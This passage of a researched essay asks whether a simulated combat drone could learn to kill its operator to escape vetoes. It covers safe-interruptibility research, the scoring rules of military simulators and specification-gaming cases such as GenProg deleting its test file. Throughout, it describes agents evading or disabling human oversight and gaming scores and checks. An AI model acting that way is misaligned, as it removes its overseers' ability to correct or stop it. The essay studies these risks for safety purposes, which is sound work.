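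*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats an actor-critic method, such as A2C, as two learners with separate objectives. The critic learns to predict scores, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Whether vetoes influence the actor depends on what the critic predicts. A2C's critic predicts the points the drone will collect with its operator in place, while soft actor-critic's critic predicts the points the drone would collect if its choices were always carried out.

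Kenton and colleagues also criticise the diagrams that Langlois and Everitt use to classify incentives, because two people can read the same diagram differently and reach opposite conclusions about safety. This criticism weakens the classification more than the main result, because Langlois and Everitt derive the behaviour of Q-learning and virtual Sarsa from the update equations, and their experiments don't depend on the diagrams.

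Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, such as REINFORCE, can easily be made safely interruptible. Training only on missions without a veto would mean discarding nearly all the data in the ten-target mission, because an operator who forbids 30% of strikes would let fewer than 3% of missions pass without one. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that removing interrupted episodes is likely to bias what the agent learns. If the operator mostly objected to strikes near schools, for instance, the remaining missions would include hardly any schools.

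### Neural networks and groups of drones

The guarantees for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa apply to tables, which store a separate number for each action in each state. A drone with cameras and radar would encounter far too many states for a table, so it would need a neural network. A network uses the same adjustable numbers for all states, so a change meant for one state also alters its estimates for others, which the proofs don't cover. The main evidence that the protection can hold with a neural network is Rainbow's result, which comes from a small network in a single room on a grid no larger than ten cells by ten. That agent learned from scratch, so the result is also weak evidence about language models, whose behavior is already shaped by training on text.

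When several agents learn together, one can also learn to discourage a human from interrupting another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam sits in the front car and often takes over to brake, which slows both cars and lowers their rewards. When Bob's car follows very closely, Adam fears a collision and doesn't brake, even though his brakes still work. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, because this prevents the braking that lowers its rewards.

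A group of drones could learn something similar. If they flew so close together that a sudden order to turn away might cause a crash, the operator would hesitate to give it. The drones would have weakened the veto without attacking anybody or breaking the radio link, so a test that looked only for those two things would miss it.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Q-learners keep a version of safe interruptibility if each one records what the whole group did. They can lose it if each records only its own actions. Suppose one drone jams a radar while another strikes the missile site, and both score when the strike succeeds. If the operator vetoes the strike, the jamming drone records that it jammed the radar and earned no points. Its log doesn't show the override, because the operator overruled only its partner. The jamming drone learns that jamming earns less while the operator is in contact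 with its partner, and it could come to favour whatever breaks that contact.

Recording the actions of the whole group quickly becomes impractical, since ten drones with five possible actions each have almost ten million combinations to evaluate in every state. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore suggest a method that needs less computation, in which every agent receives a signal when any of them is interrupted, and all of them leave that step out of their training. They prove that this restores the guarantee for agents that record only their own actions, as long as interruptions depend on the state and the actions taken, and not on how the step turned out. The proof again applies to tables. They leave neural networks to future work and warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into.

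## How combat simulations score their agents

A drone can learn to remove its operator only in a simulator where the operator's vetoes lower its score. Military laboratories, contractors and universities have published the scoring rules for many of their simulated battles. We can use these rules to check two assumptions in Hamilton's story: that a military team would score its drone on destroyed targets, and that its simulator would include an operator who can forbid a strike and whom the drone can attack.

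### Artificial commanders for a land battle

The US Army Research Laboratory adapted *StarCraft II*, a commercial strategy game, to train an "artificial commander". In its TigerClaw scenario, a brigade must cross a dry river bed and defeat the force on the other side. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues gave the game's units military symbols and roughly realistic ranges and speeds, with siege tanks standing for armour and marines for infantry (*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, 2021).

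The game normally scores players on the resource value of their units and buildings, but the team replaced this with its own score. The commander earned 10 points when its force crossed the river bed and 10 for each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 points when its force retreated and 10 for each of its own units that the enemy destroyed. An attack that destroyed three enemy units and lost two friendly ones therefore earned as much as crossing the river bed.

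Hamilton's drone initially lost no points for damage to its own side. Casualty figures from a later TigerClaw experiment show how much such a score can leave out. In *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022) trained one commander on whole battles. Another started near the end of a battle a human had played, then from earlier and earlier points in that battle as it improved. Both commanders received the battlefield as an image.

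The commander that fought whole battles destroyed more enemy units per battle than the other commander (15.0 against 13.2), but it also lost more of its own (13.6 against 2.9). With the river crossing left out and only kills counted, it would have won by 150 points to 132. Once friendly losses were counted too, it scored only about 15 points, against 102 for the other commander.

Goecks and colleagues also trained a commander in OpSim, a military planning tool that connects to the Army's command software. The commander earned 1 point for destroying an enemy unit and 0.5 for damaging one, and lost the same amounts when its own units were destroyed or damaged. At every step it also lost 0.01 points for each kilometre between a unit and its destination. If a unit waited for ten steps ten kilometres from its destination, the commander therefore lost 1 point, as much as if the unit had been destroyed.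 With a score like this, an order to wait would lower the commander's total even if it later destroyed every target.

After 212,000 simulated battles, the OpSim commander lost an average of 0.4 units per battle, while a commander that followed rules written by military experts lost about 4. It also destroyed more enemy units, 8.4 compared with 5.4. OpSim normally ranks plans by casualties, lost equipment, and ammunition and fuel use, but the training score left out ammunition and fuel. The score would therefore not have penalized a shot at a ground station, though the commander would have lost the chance to fire at something else.

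Goecks and colleagues worry that such commanders will sacrifice units whenever that raises the final score, which a human commander might not accept. For this reason they deducted points for losses, but they found it hard to balance the deduction against the other goals.

In TigerClaw, the software takes the operator's role. The team changed the friendly units so that they would not fire, even in self-defence, unless the player or the trained commander ordered it. The agent therefore approves every attack itself, and there is no veto for it to escape because nobody in the scenario can overrule it.

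### Dogfights

The human in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials was an opponent. The contest ran from 2019 to 2020 in a simulator built by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where programs from eight teams flew F-16s in one-on-one fights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winning program, from Heron Systems, then beat an F-16 pilot wearing a virtual reality headset by five fights to none. The aim was to shoot him down, and neither side had anyone who could tell it to hold fire.

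An aircraft scored by damaging its opponent, which it did without firing a simulated shot, by keeping the opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, 500 to 3,000 feet away. It did twice as much damage per second at 1,000 feet as at 2,000. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it flew below 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

An untrained program almost never gets its opponent into that cone, so it may never earn a point to learn from. Lockheed Martin's team, which came second, therefore wrote its own rewards. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, the program earned points for these things:

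- pointing at the opponent from behind
- closing in from behind
- holding the opponent in its sights

The program lost points when the opponent achieved the same against it, when it flew too low, and when it came so close from behind that it might overshoot. The policy that chose between the program's flying styles weighted a good firing position at 5 and the opponent's firing position at −5, so danger to the program counted about as much as the damage it could do.

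A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the trained policies, and the team kept adjusting the rewards in response. Hamilton's story matches real practice in this respect, since his trainers did much the same when they saw the drone attack its operator and added a penalty. DeMay and colleagues caution that shaped rewards often encourage unintended behaviour. For their own practice opponents, they mostly used the final score and a series of gradually harder tasks.

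Lockheed Martin's settings would have made an attack on an operator very unlikely to raise an agent's score. The team used a discount factor γ of 0.99, and the policy that chose the flying style acted ten times a second, so a point earned a minute later counted for about 0.25% as much as one earned immediately. Suppose a drone with these settings reached a missile site every minute and gave up the first one to attack its operator. Even on an endless mission, the attack would raise its discounted score only if the operator would otherwise have vetoed more than 99.7% of strikes.

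These settings suit a five-minute dogfight, but a team training a drone for a long mission would need to count rewards further into the future. If the team otherwise copied Lockheed Martin's method, vetoes would probably affect what the drone learned. Lockheed Martin used soft actor-critic. Overrides can have no effect on what that algorithm learns if it uses only one step of observed reward, but Lockheed Martin's version used up to 25.

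### Rewards when missiles miss by chance

*Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations* (Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, 2015) compares three ways to reward two simulated fighters that learn to shoot down a third. The Dutch researchers wanted computer-controlled opponents for pilots in training, and found that their agents were learning the wrong lessons because whether a missile hits depends partly on luck, not just on how well it was aimed.

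The simplest score was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A more detailed score, from their earlier work, put three quarters of the weight on winning, an eighth on how long the fight took and an eighth on missiles. The missile part rewarded a winning team for saving missiles and a losing team for firing them.

The new score was based on the quality of the shot instead of its result. A missile's chance of a kill fell steadily with the distance it had flown, from 1 at no distance to 0 at 80 kilometres. The first missile to arrive added its chance of a kill to the score, and each later one added its own chance multiplied by what remained of one point. If the first missile flew 20 kilometres, it added 0.75. A second that flew 40 kilometres had an even chance of a kill, so it added half of the remaining 0.25, or 0.125.

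To use this score, the team made the missiles harmless during training. Each missile calculated whether it would have hit, but the target kept flying. The agents trained this way won significantly more fights than those trained with the other two scores.

Such a score would also make an advantage from attacking the operator easier to detect, because rewarding the expected result removes the chance hits and misses of real missiles. Those would add to the variation that the vetoes already cause, and training would need more missions to tell the two policies apart.

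### Air combat in 2025 and 2026

Many recent scores treat a kill and a loss as equal and opposite. *Light Aircraft Game* (2025) gives 200 points for shooting down an enemy and deducts 200 for being shot down, with smaller terms for altitude and position. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) covers combat beyond visual range, where aircraft fire missiles at opponents they see only on radar. It gives 1,000 points for victory and deducts 1,000 for defeat, with small rewards for pointing at a nearby enemy and a penalty when an incoming missile gets too close. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) also scores wins and losses, and it adds points for each enemy aircraft lost and subtracts points for each friendly one. The whole team shares these points.

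Some simulations deduct points for using ammunition. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deducts 0.1 per shot while an aircraft manoeuvres for position, and 5 if it crashes or the enemy destroys it. A separate attack policy gets a larger reward for a kill from behind. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), each aircraft has five missiles and five countermeasures, and loses points every time it uses one.

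A penalty for using ammunition would do little to protect Hamilton's operator. Suppose the scoring in the ten-target mission deducted a tenth of a point for each missile fired. The obedient drone would fire seven and score 6.3. The drone that attacked its operator would fire all ten, one of them at the ground station, and score 8. The penalty would reduce the advantage of attacking from 2 points to 1.7.

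Other scores don't depend on kills. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) rewards a team of two for pointing at its opponents while they point away. If a friendly aircraft points 30 degrees away from its target and the target points 120 degrees away from it, the pair scores (120 − 30) / 180, or 0.5. The team's score is the average over all such pairs.

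Researchers can also change the score without changing the simulator. *BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for combat beyond visual range, lets the user set a weight for each term in the score, including missile results, survival, evasion and penalties for launching missiles. A weight of zero switches a term off. Someone who kept only the missile results would have a score much like the one in Hamilton's story. The simulator can also show how many points each term contributed, which would help a developer notice a policy earning points in an unexpected way.

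### Attacks on air defences

Hamilton chose a realistic mission. Three years before he spoke, researchers were already training agents to attack missile sites and radars, which the military calls suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD). *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a RAND Corporation report, used highly simplified SEAD missions in AFSIM, a standard Defense Department combat simulator. The simulated strike aircraft learned to work with jammers and decoys against a missile site.

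AFSIM calculates what the aircraft and missile sites do to each other, and the research team decides what earns points. Zhang and colleagues warn that the choice of reward can change behaviour drastically and unexpectedly, and recommend that designers take care to capture "risk and intent". In another RAND report, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues add that people unfamiliar with a military task might not recognise undesirable behaviour, and so could not write a suitable reward. Hamilton's trainers made this kind of mistake when they did not think to penalise an attack on the operator until it had happened.

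The Air Force has trained agents for similar missions at its graduate school, the Air Force Institute of Technology. Goodwill's 2021 master's thesis there, *The Autonomous Attack Aviation Problem*, models an unmanned aircraft that chooses ground targets and the route between them. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Maneuvering and Firing Decisions in SEAD Operations* (Garcia, 2025) is even closer to Hamilton's set-up. Garcia used AFSIM to train an unmanned aircraft that decides how to manoeuvre and when to fire in three SEAD missions of increasing difficulty. Garcia also tuned the training settings to make unplanned strategies more likely, because finding them was one of the aims.

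In other work, the agent tries to avoid the missile sites. In one version of the open simulator in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an aircraft must reach a safe point without entering the range of enemy missiles, using an out-of-date map of their positions. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) rewards a drone for approaching and reaching its destination, and penalises it for coming within an enemy's detection range. Neither task includes a strike, so a human who forbade one would not affect either agent's score.

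### Assigning weapons to targets

A weapon system may also have to decide which weapon to use against which target. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) treats this as a calculation for a network of armed platforms. Each target has a value and each weapon has a cost, and the aim is to minimize the value of the targets likely to survive plus the cost of the weapons used.

Suppose a target is worth 10, a weapon costs 2, and each weapon has a 70% chance of destroying the target. The first weapon reduces the target's expected surviving value by 7, for a net gain of 5. The second reduces it by another 2.1, for a net gain of 0.1. A third would reduce it by only 0.63 and cost 2, so the best plan uses two. If a human forbade strikes on this target, the expected surviving value plus weapon costs would be 5.1 higher than under that plan, so a veto counts as a loss here too.

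Defensive systems can leave kills out of the score. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025), an agent chooses which incoming drone each defensive weapon should engage. The agent earns nothing for shooting drones down and loses points only when a drone reaches a defended zone. The loss equals the drone's explosive power multiplied by the value of the zone.

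This scoring rule comes closer to what the defender wants, but the agent would still lose points if an operator vetoed a shot at a drone that then hit a valuable zone. The operator might have had a good reason, such as an airliner behind the drone, but the veto would look like a mistake unless the score also counted the danger to the airliner.

Command posts appear in this field as places to defend. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a language model to assign ten interceptors to ten incoming threats that endanger three sites, such as air bases or command sites. The interceptors can't attack a command site in this simulation because the model assigns them only to the numbered threats.

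### A ground station that the agent protects

The published simulation closest to Hamilton's story has a ground station, an opponent trying to destroy it, and an agent that learned to keep it safe. Chance, Pender and colleagues built the simulation for Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, and describe it in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*. They wanted to help British and allied planners predict what an enemy might do, so they trained the agent to play the enemy, called Red.

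The mission ran in RET, an open-source simulator. Red's aircraft had to stop the opposing Blue force from capturing two bridges. An aircraft earned 1 point for each Blue unit it destroyed. Once Red had destroyed all the Blue armour, every surviving Red unit earned another point. A small deduction at each step discouraged delay. The score had no separate penalty for losing an aircraft, though a lost aircraft did not earn the point for surviving.

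Both sides had an unarmed command unit. Red also had a reconnaissance satellite and a ground station, which periodically showed its aircraft the whole battlefield. A Blue strike aircraft had orders to destroy the station. After 40 million training steps, Red's fighters gathered in the south-west of the map, where they could intercept that aircraft. Chance and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned it won more often when it kept receiving satellite reports. The agent won 91% of its missions, compared with 27% for a plan written by a human.

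The station sent information and no vetoes, so the agent had good reason to protect it. A real operator's link might carry both. In the ten-target mission, an obedient drone scores 7, and one that uses a missile on the ground station has nine left. If destroying the station also cuts off the reports the drone uses to find targets, it must still find and destroy more than seven targets with those nine missiles, a success rate above 78%, for the attack to raise its score. A drone that depends heavily on the station for information would therefore do better to leave it alone, unless it could kill the operator without interrupting the reports.

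Chance and colleagues also trained an agent in *Command: Modern Operations*, a detailed commercial wargame that the US armed forces and the British defence ministry use. Red defended a stretch of coast. The team again wrote its own scoring rules. A unit earned 0.5 points for moving and 5 for attacking an enemy, whether or not the attack succeeded. Winning earned 100 points plus one for each unused step of the 10,800 available, so a win after 3,000 steps was worth 7,900 points, as much as 1,580 attacks. A unit lost 10 points for straying too far but none for being destroyed by the enemy.

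Some of the agents in this scenario also earned points for curiosity. A second neural network predicted what would happen next, and the agent earned more when the prediction was wrong. The agent that combined this bonus with the ordinary score won 85% of its missions, more than agents with either reward alone. A bonus like this would make Hamilton's outcome easier to find. The first time a drone hit its own ground station, the second network would probably fail to predict the sudden absence of vetoes, so the drone would earn the bonus as well as points for the extra strikes.

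### The scoring rules side by side

The table covers the simulations whose designers describe their scoring and contents most fully. "None described" means that no such thing appears in the published description.

| Simulation | What earns points | What loses points | Do friendly losses count? | Operator or command post | Can it be attacked? | Human veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TigerClaw | Crossing the river; enemy units destroyed | Retreating; own units lost | Yes | None described | No | None described |
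| OpSim | Enemy units damaged or destroyed | Own units damaged or destroyed; distance from the goal | Yes | None described | No | None described |
| AlphaDogfight, contest score | Damage to the opponent | Nothing | Only by ending the fight | None | No | None |
| AlphaDogfight, Lockheed Martin | Good firing positions | Opponent's firing positions; flying too low or too close | As danger to the aircraft | None | No | None |
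| Dutch missile score | Likely hits | Nothing | No | None described | No | None described |
| Light Aircraft Game | Kills; good position | Being shot down; unsafe flying | Yes | None described | No | None described |
| DRG-MAPPO | Winning; kills; good position | Losing; own aircraft lost; missile threats | Yes | None described | No | None described |
| Command, coastal defence | Moving; attacking; winning quickly | Leaving the area | No | None described | No | None described |
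| RET, attack on armour | Enemy units destroyed; destroying all the armour | Time | Lost units miss the final point | Command units and a ground station | Yes, the enemy attacks the station | None described |
| Drone-swarm defence | Nothing | Damage to defended zones | Yes, as damage to the zones | None described | No | None described |
| Distributed Marginal Return | Less surviving target value | Weapons used | No | None described | No | None described |
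| Defence of three sites | No points; instructions to protect the sites | No points | Sites matter by priority | Possibly, as a defended site | Yes, by the enemy | None described |

Eight of the twelve reward destroyed targets, damage or likely hits, so Hamilton's assumption about the score was reasonable, although his version was cruder than most. Four of those eight also deduct points for friendly losses. The scores in RET and the Dutch experiment are closest to his, because they give points for successful attacks and deduct nothing for friendly losses. A deduction for friendly losses could deter an attack on the operator only if the score counted the operator as a friendly unit.

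A score can put an agent in conflict with its operator even if it doesn't count kills. TigerClaw's commander could earn points by crossing a river, and the agent that defended against drones could only avoid losing points. In either case, a human who could forbid the action that led to those results would lower the score by doing so. The conflict can arise whenever a score depends on something the operator can stop and doesn't account for the operator's reason for stopping it.

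None of the twelve describes a human overruling an agent's decision to fire, which is the veto that Hamilton's story needs. Some have a human opponent, some have a command post, and RET has a ground station whose loss changes what the agent can do. An agent trained in one of these simulations, as published, could not have learned to kill its operator to escape a veto. The third of the five conditions, that the simulator makes removal possible, would not be met however badly someone had written the score.

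The other conditions look easier to meet. The OpSim commander learned with A2C, the same method used to train the agent that pressed the button in the off-switch room. TigerClaw used a closely related method, and both British agents used PPO, which should give similar results. The British team also trained its RET agent with a reward horizon of 360 ten-second steps, the full hour of the mission, so points earned long after an attack could still influence what the agent learned.

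Adding a veto would not be hard. RET already has a ground station that a missile can destroy, and destroying it already affects Red's aircraft. A programmer would have to let the station block some of Red's shots, stop the blocking when the station is destroyed, and allow Red to fire at its own side. One person added the missile zones, terrain and sensor to the simulator with the out-of-date map within a week, according to its team. Changing RET might take longer, but the work would be similar.

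*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) finds that current work concentrates on fully autonomous operations. This focus is the main reason the veto is missing. Many of the studies also assume perfect or nearly perfect communication between aircraft, so their agents cannot learn what happens when a link fails or how to break one. The survey lists unreliable communication as a gap that several research teams want to fill. Modeling it would make the simulations more realistic, but would also supply one of the conditions that Hamilton's story requires.

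Some work on combat simulations is classified and cannot be checked. Only six of the 22 studies in Pierron and Lahire's main table released their code. The performance of real military radars and sensors is usually secret, so even open simulators rely on guesses about it. Some unclassified work is restricted too. The article on AlphaDogfight draws on a final report marked "For Official Use Only", and Garcia's thesis went online only after an embargo. A classified simulator could contain an operator, a veto and a way to attack both, and its score could be as crude as the one Hamilton described.

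## What exploits training finds in practice

Even in a simulator with an operator, a veto and a way to attack both, a drone can learn the attack only if it carries one out during training, because most reinforcement learning strengthens things the agent has already done. The drone must therefore destroy the operator or the communication tower by accident often enough for the extra points that follow to reinforce the attack.

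The drone doesn't need to know what an operator is to learn to fire on the operator's ground station. In OpSim, Goecks and colleagues gave their artificial commander a list of 17 features, such as damage, position and remaining ammunition. A similar simulator would represent a ground station as a few more numbers. If shots at an object with those numbers tend to come before high scores, training makes such shots more likely.

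### The odds of an accidental attack

Suppose an untrained drone picks at random among five actions at every step. A given sequence of six actions then comes up once in 15,625 tries, or about 64 times in a million. A given sequence of twelve comes up once in 244 million tries.

Whether the drone is likely to find the attack at those odds depends on how long it trains. Goecks and colleagues ran about 12,800 *StarCraft II* battles a day, or 8 million steps, and their agents needed more than 40 million steps to perform well. At that rate, 40 million steps take five days and 64,000 battles. If the drone could begin its attack only at the start of a battle, a six-step attack would happen about four times in those five days, and a twelve-step attack would have a 1 in 3,800 chance of happening at all. If it could begin at any step, the six-step attack would happen about 2,560 times, and the twelve-step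 attack would have a 15% chance of happening. The odds for a real attack would fall somewhere in between, because it would work from only some positions.

These figures assume that only one exact sequence hits the station. If a thousand different twelve-step sequences did, the odds would improve to one in 244,000. The odds get worse when there are more actions to choose from. The OpSim commander had twelve, so a given six-step sequence would come up once in about 3 million tries.

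How much each action accomplishes matters even more. The AlphaDogfight programs adjusted an aircraft's controls 50 times a second, so a ten-second attack run takes 500 steps, and random stick movements mostly cancel out. But a drone that picks targets at random from a list of ten missile sites and one ground station will pick the station once in eleven tries, on average. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, most earlier research on learned air combat either gave the agent such high-level actions or used a crude simulator. Either choice reduces the computation needed for training, but high-level actions would also make accidental attacks on the station common.

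The odds of finding the exploit also change during training. Once the drone has learned to fly to a missile site and fire, it no longer has to stumble on the whole sequence. It only has to repeat it on the wrong object, and a ground station with a large antenna might look much like a missile site's radar. But a trained policy experiments less. Lockheed Martin's algorithm, soft actor-critic, counters this by rewarding varied choices, and it leaves the policy most random in states that offer little reward. A drone whose strike has just been vetoed could be in such a state, which would make an unusual action more likely.

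### From a lucky hit to a habit

Training also has to identify which of the many actions in a mission contributed to the score, a problem researchers call credit assignment. In the ten-target mission, attacking the operator at the start raises the average score by two points. But a stray shot can hit the operator at any point in the mission, and the gain shrinks as fewer targets remain.

Averaged over the whole mission, a stray hit adds 0.65 points to the drone's score. Luck with the vetoes typically moves an obedient drone's score by about 1.4 points in either direction, so training would need roughly twenty stray hits before the gain was clearly distinguishable from luck. Four hits in five days would probably be too few, while 2,560 would be plenty.

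Training changes the drone's behavior before the evidence is clear, though. A few lucky missions could make the attack more likely, which would produce more hits to learn from, while a few unlucky ones could suppress it. Two runs of the same program with different random numbers could therefore produce one drone that attacks its operator and one that doesn't.

The delay between the attack and the gain also makes the attack harder to learn. Lockheed Martin's program counted at most half a second of actual rewards before relying on its own estimate of what would follow, so points from strikes several minutes later could reinforce the decision to attack only through that estimate. The network would have to learn that a mission is worth more once the station is gone. It couldn't learn this unless its observations included some sign of the loss, such as a damage reading or a dead radio link. An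 algorithm that learns from each mission's total score doesn't need such a sign, but its training signal is noisier.

### How designers change the odds

Reward shaping can make an almost impossible discovery easy. If every correct step towards the ground station earned a small reward, the drone could learn the steps one at a time, in about five tries each. A six-step attack would then take about 30 tries instead of 15,625, and a twelve-step attack about 60 instead of 244 million.

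A designer might reward a drone for approaching radio sources, to lead it to enemy radars. That would also reward it for approaching its own operator's transmitter, which nobody would do intentionally. Rewarding only progress towards known missile sites would give the drone less incentive to go near the transmitter.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Specification gaming* that shaping can also change which policy scores best. To prevent this, designers can use "potential-based" shaping, in which an agent that gains points for moving to a better position loses them if it moves back. One team rewarded a simulated bicycle for progress towards a goal without penalising it for moving away, and the bicycle learned to ride in circles.

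Designers also use a curriculum, a series of tasks that starts easy and gets harder. Lockheed Martin's team mostly trained its two shooting policies from positions where one aircraft already had the other in its sights. The team also gave both aircraft ten times their normal health, because some fights had ended one step after the first hit. Both changes gave the policies far more experience of shooting and being shot at.

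If a lesson started the drone four steps into a six-step attack on its operator, the chance of completing the attack at random would rise to one in 25. This could happen unintentionally if a lesson started the drone in the air, armed and close to a group of objects that included the ground station. The order of the lessons also matters. If the early ones had a station but no vetoes, hitting the station would only waste a missile, and training would discourage such shots before they could increase the drone's reward.

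In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. DeMay and colleagues kept a library of earlier versions of their dogfighting program and matched each new version against them, usually the more skilled ones. As the opponents improve, they create situations that no programmer planned.

A drone could also learn from an enemy attack that losing its operator raises its score. In RET, the British simulation, an enemy aircraft had orders to destroy the ground station. If that station also sent vetoes, the drone would sometimes lose its operator without having fired at the station, and would then score more. In the ten-target mission, a drone scores 10 if the enemy removes its operator at the start, 9 if it attacks the operator itself, and 7 if it obeys. A drone that was supposed to protect its station might therefore learn to leave it undefended, and a tester who watched only for attacks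 on friendly forces would miss this.

### The boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of specification gaming, in which an agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game where players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race, but the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they returned. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

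The boat's trick is much easier to learn than operator removal. Each target in the lagoon earned points at once, so training could easily link those points to the turn that hit it, whereas a shot at the operator would raise the score only later. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations as a remedy, since most people would try to finish the race. Demonstrations would also make an accidental attack on the operator rarer, because people flying the missions would hardly ever attack the operator.

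### What the catalogue contains

The boat appears in a catalogue of specification gaming that Krakovna maintained at DeepMind. A copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021, so it leaves out what agents built on language models have done since. Many of the cases come from reinforcement learning, and many others come from evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a population of candidate designs and keep the ones that score best.

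The table sorts the entries by what the search exploited. The counts are rough, because some entries would fit in more than one row.

| What the search exploited | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring rule or the rules of the task | 28 | A robot vacuum cleaner that lost points for hitting its bumpers learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back |
| An error in the physics, software or hardware | 23 | Simulated creatures clapped parts of their bodies together to get free energy from a collision bug |
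| Whatever judged or tested the result | 8 | A robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping it |
| A quirk of the data or surroundings | 3 | A circuit that should have produced its own oscillating signal picked up signals from nearby computers |

A few entries in the catalogue resemble the attack on the communication tower, because the search removed something that was limiting the score. In a game of hide-and-seek, agents trained with PPO learned to exploit the simulator's physics. Seekers could use a ramp to launch themselves upwards at a wall, and hiders learned to push the ramps out of the play area. This is the best evidence there that reinforcement learning can discover sabotage whose benefit comes later.

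In another case, researchers purposely disabled a robot arm's gripper, and an evolutionary algorithm found a way to force the gripper open by hitting it against a box. A third case involved GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs software. Its score depended on whether the repaired program's output matched the correct answers in a file. GenProg deleted the file and had the program output nothing, which counted as a match.

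But evolutionary algorithms like GenProg score each attempt as a whole, whereas reinforcement learning, if used to train a drone, would usually have to estimate which steps earned the points.

### Flight, combat and war games

The oldest aviation case in the catalogue dates from 1998, when an evolutionary algorithm was used to design a controller for landing aircraft. It found controllers that produced forces too large for the simulator to represent. The simulator recorded these forces as zero, so the landings got a perfect score, though the same controllers would have been disastrous on a real aircraft.

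The winning AlphaDogfight program, built by Heron Systems, favoured head-on attacks that human pilots avoid. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) reports that the program turned towards its opponent at once, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, Air Force and Navy pilots normally may not face off directly or come within 500 feet of each other. The rule prevents accidents, but it is also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

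DeMay and colleagues, who ran the contest, also attribute Heron's success mainly to accurate forward gun attacks. The human pilot survived the early head-on passes only in the last of the five fights, by manoeuvring sharply, and he still lost that fight.

Lockheed Martin's program shows how a score can lead to such attacks. Its two shooting policies got no extra credit for being behind the opponent, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. They lost points when the opponent had a good shot at them, but not for flying too close. The published contest rules mention neither debris nor collisions, so the programs were exploiting the absence of a danger that real pilots face. Neither account gives Heron's reward function, so its designers may have encouraged the tactic on purpose.

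The programs also had perfect information about the opponent's position, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 1,500 feet per second spend less than two seconds in the zone where a shot counts. Keeping the opponent inside a narrow cone for that long would be much harder with real sensors.

In Goecks and colleagues' early experiments, the artificial commander learned to drive armoured vehicles across terrain that should have been impassable. The river bed in TigerClaw has only a few crossing points, so a flaw like that could make the scenario much easier. Goecks and colleagues warn that exploits often go unnoticed during training and are found only when someone examines what the trained agent does. Checking the score doesn't help, because an exploit raises it just as a good tactic would.

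The same kind of search also finds good tactics. The OpSim commander learned to fight with its strongest armoured and infantry units and keep the vulnerable ones away from the enemy. Krakovna and colleagues point out that researchers have no objective way to separate clever solutions from exploits, since both are unexpected ways to get a high score. They also expect exploits to become a bigger problem as algorithms improve, because stronger algorithms may find loopholes that weaker ones miss.

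In another catalogue entry, from 2008, an evolutionary algorithm bred players for a strategy game. The algorithm was more likely to eliminate players that lost, and several evolved ways to crash the game before they could lose. Crashing the game was outside its rules, as attacking the operator would be outside a drone's mission.

### How Eurisko won its war game

The most famous war game in the catalogue is Traveller, in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of one trillion credits. Eurisko, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, won the 1981 US championship. It designed fleets, simulated battles between them and built on the winners, a method similar to reinforcement learning, though not strictly the same.

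According to the catalogue, Eurisko won with a very large number of "stationary and defenseless ships". *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) gives a different account, based on interviews with Lenat. The fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow because of their heavy armour, and carried many small weapons. Most opponents had about twenty lightly armoured ships with one enormous gun each. In the first battle, Eurisko lost 50 ships and destroyed 19 of its opponent's 20. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, posted by collins355 on the game publisher's forum, lists 75 armoured missile ships among the 96, which supports Johnson's account, at least for 1981.

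One of Eurisko's best designs came from the kind of accident that a drone would need in order to learn to remove its operator. In a simulated battle, a lifeboat stayed afloat round after round once the rest of its fleet was gone. Eurisko then added a tiny, unarmed, extremely agile ship that enemies could hardly ever hit, so the fleet could survive even if it lost every other ship. Eurisko took about 10,000 simulated battles to arrive at the winning fleet.

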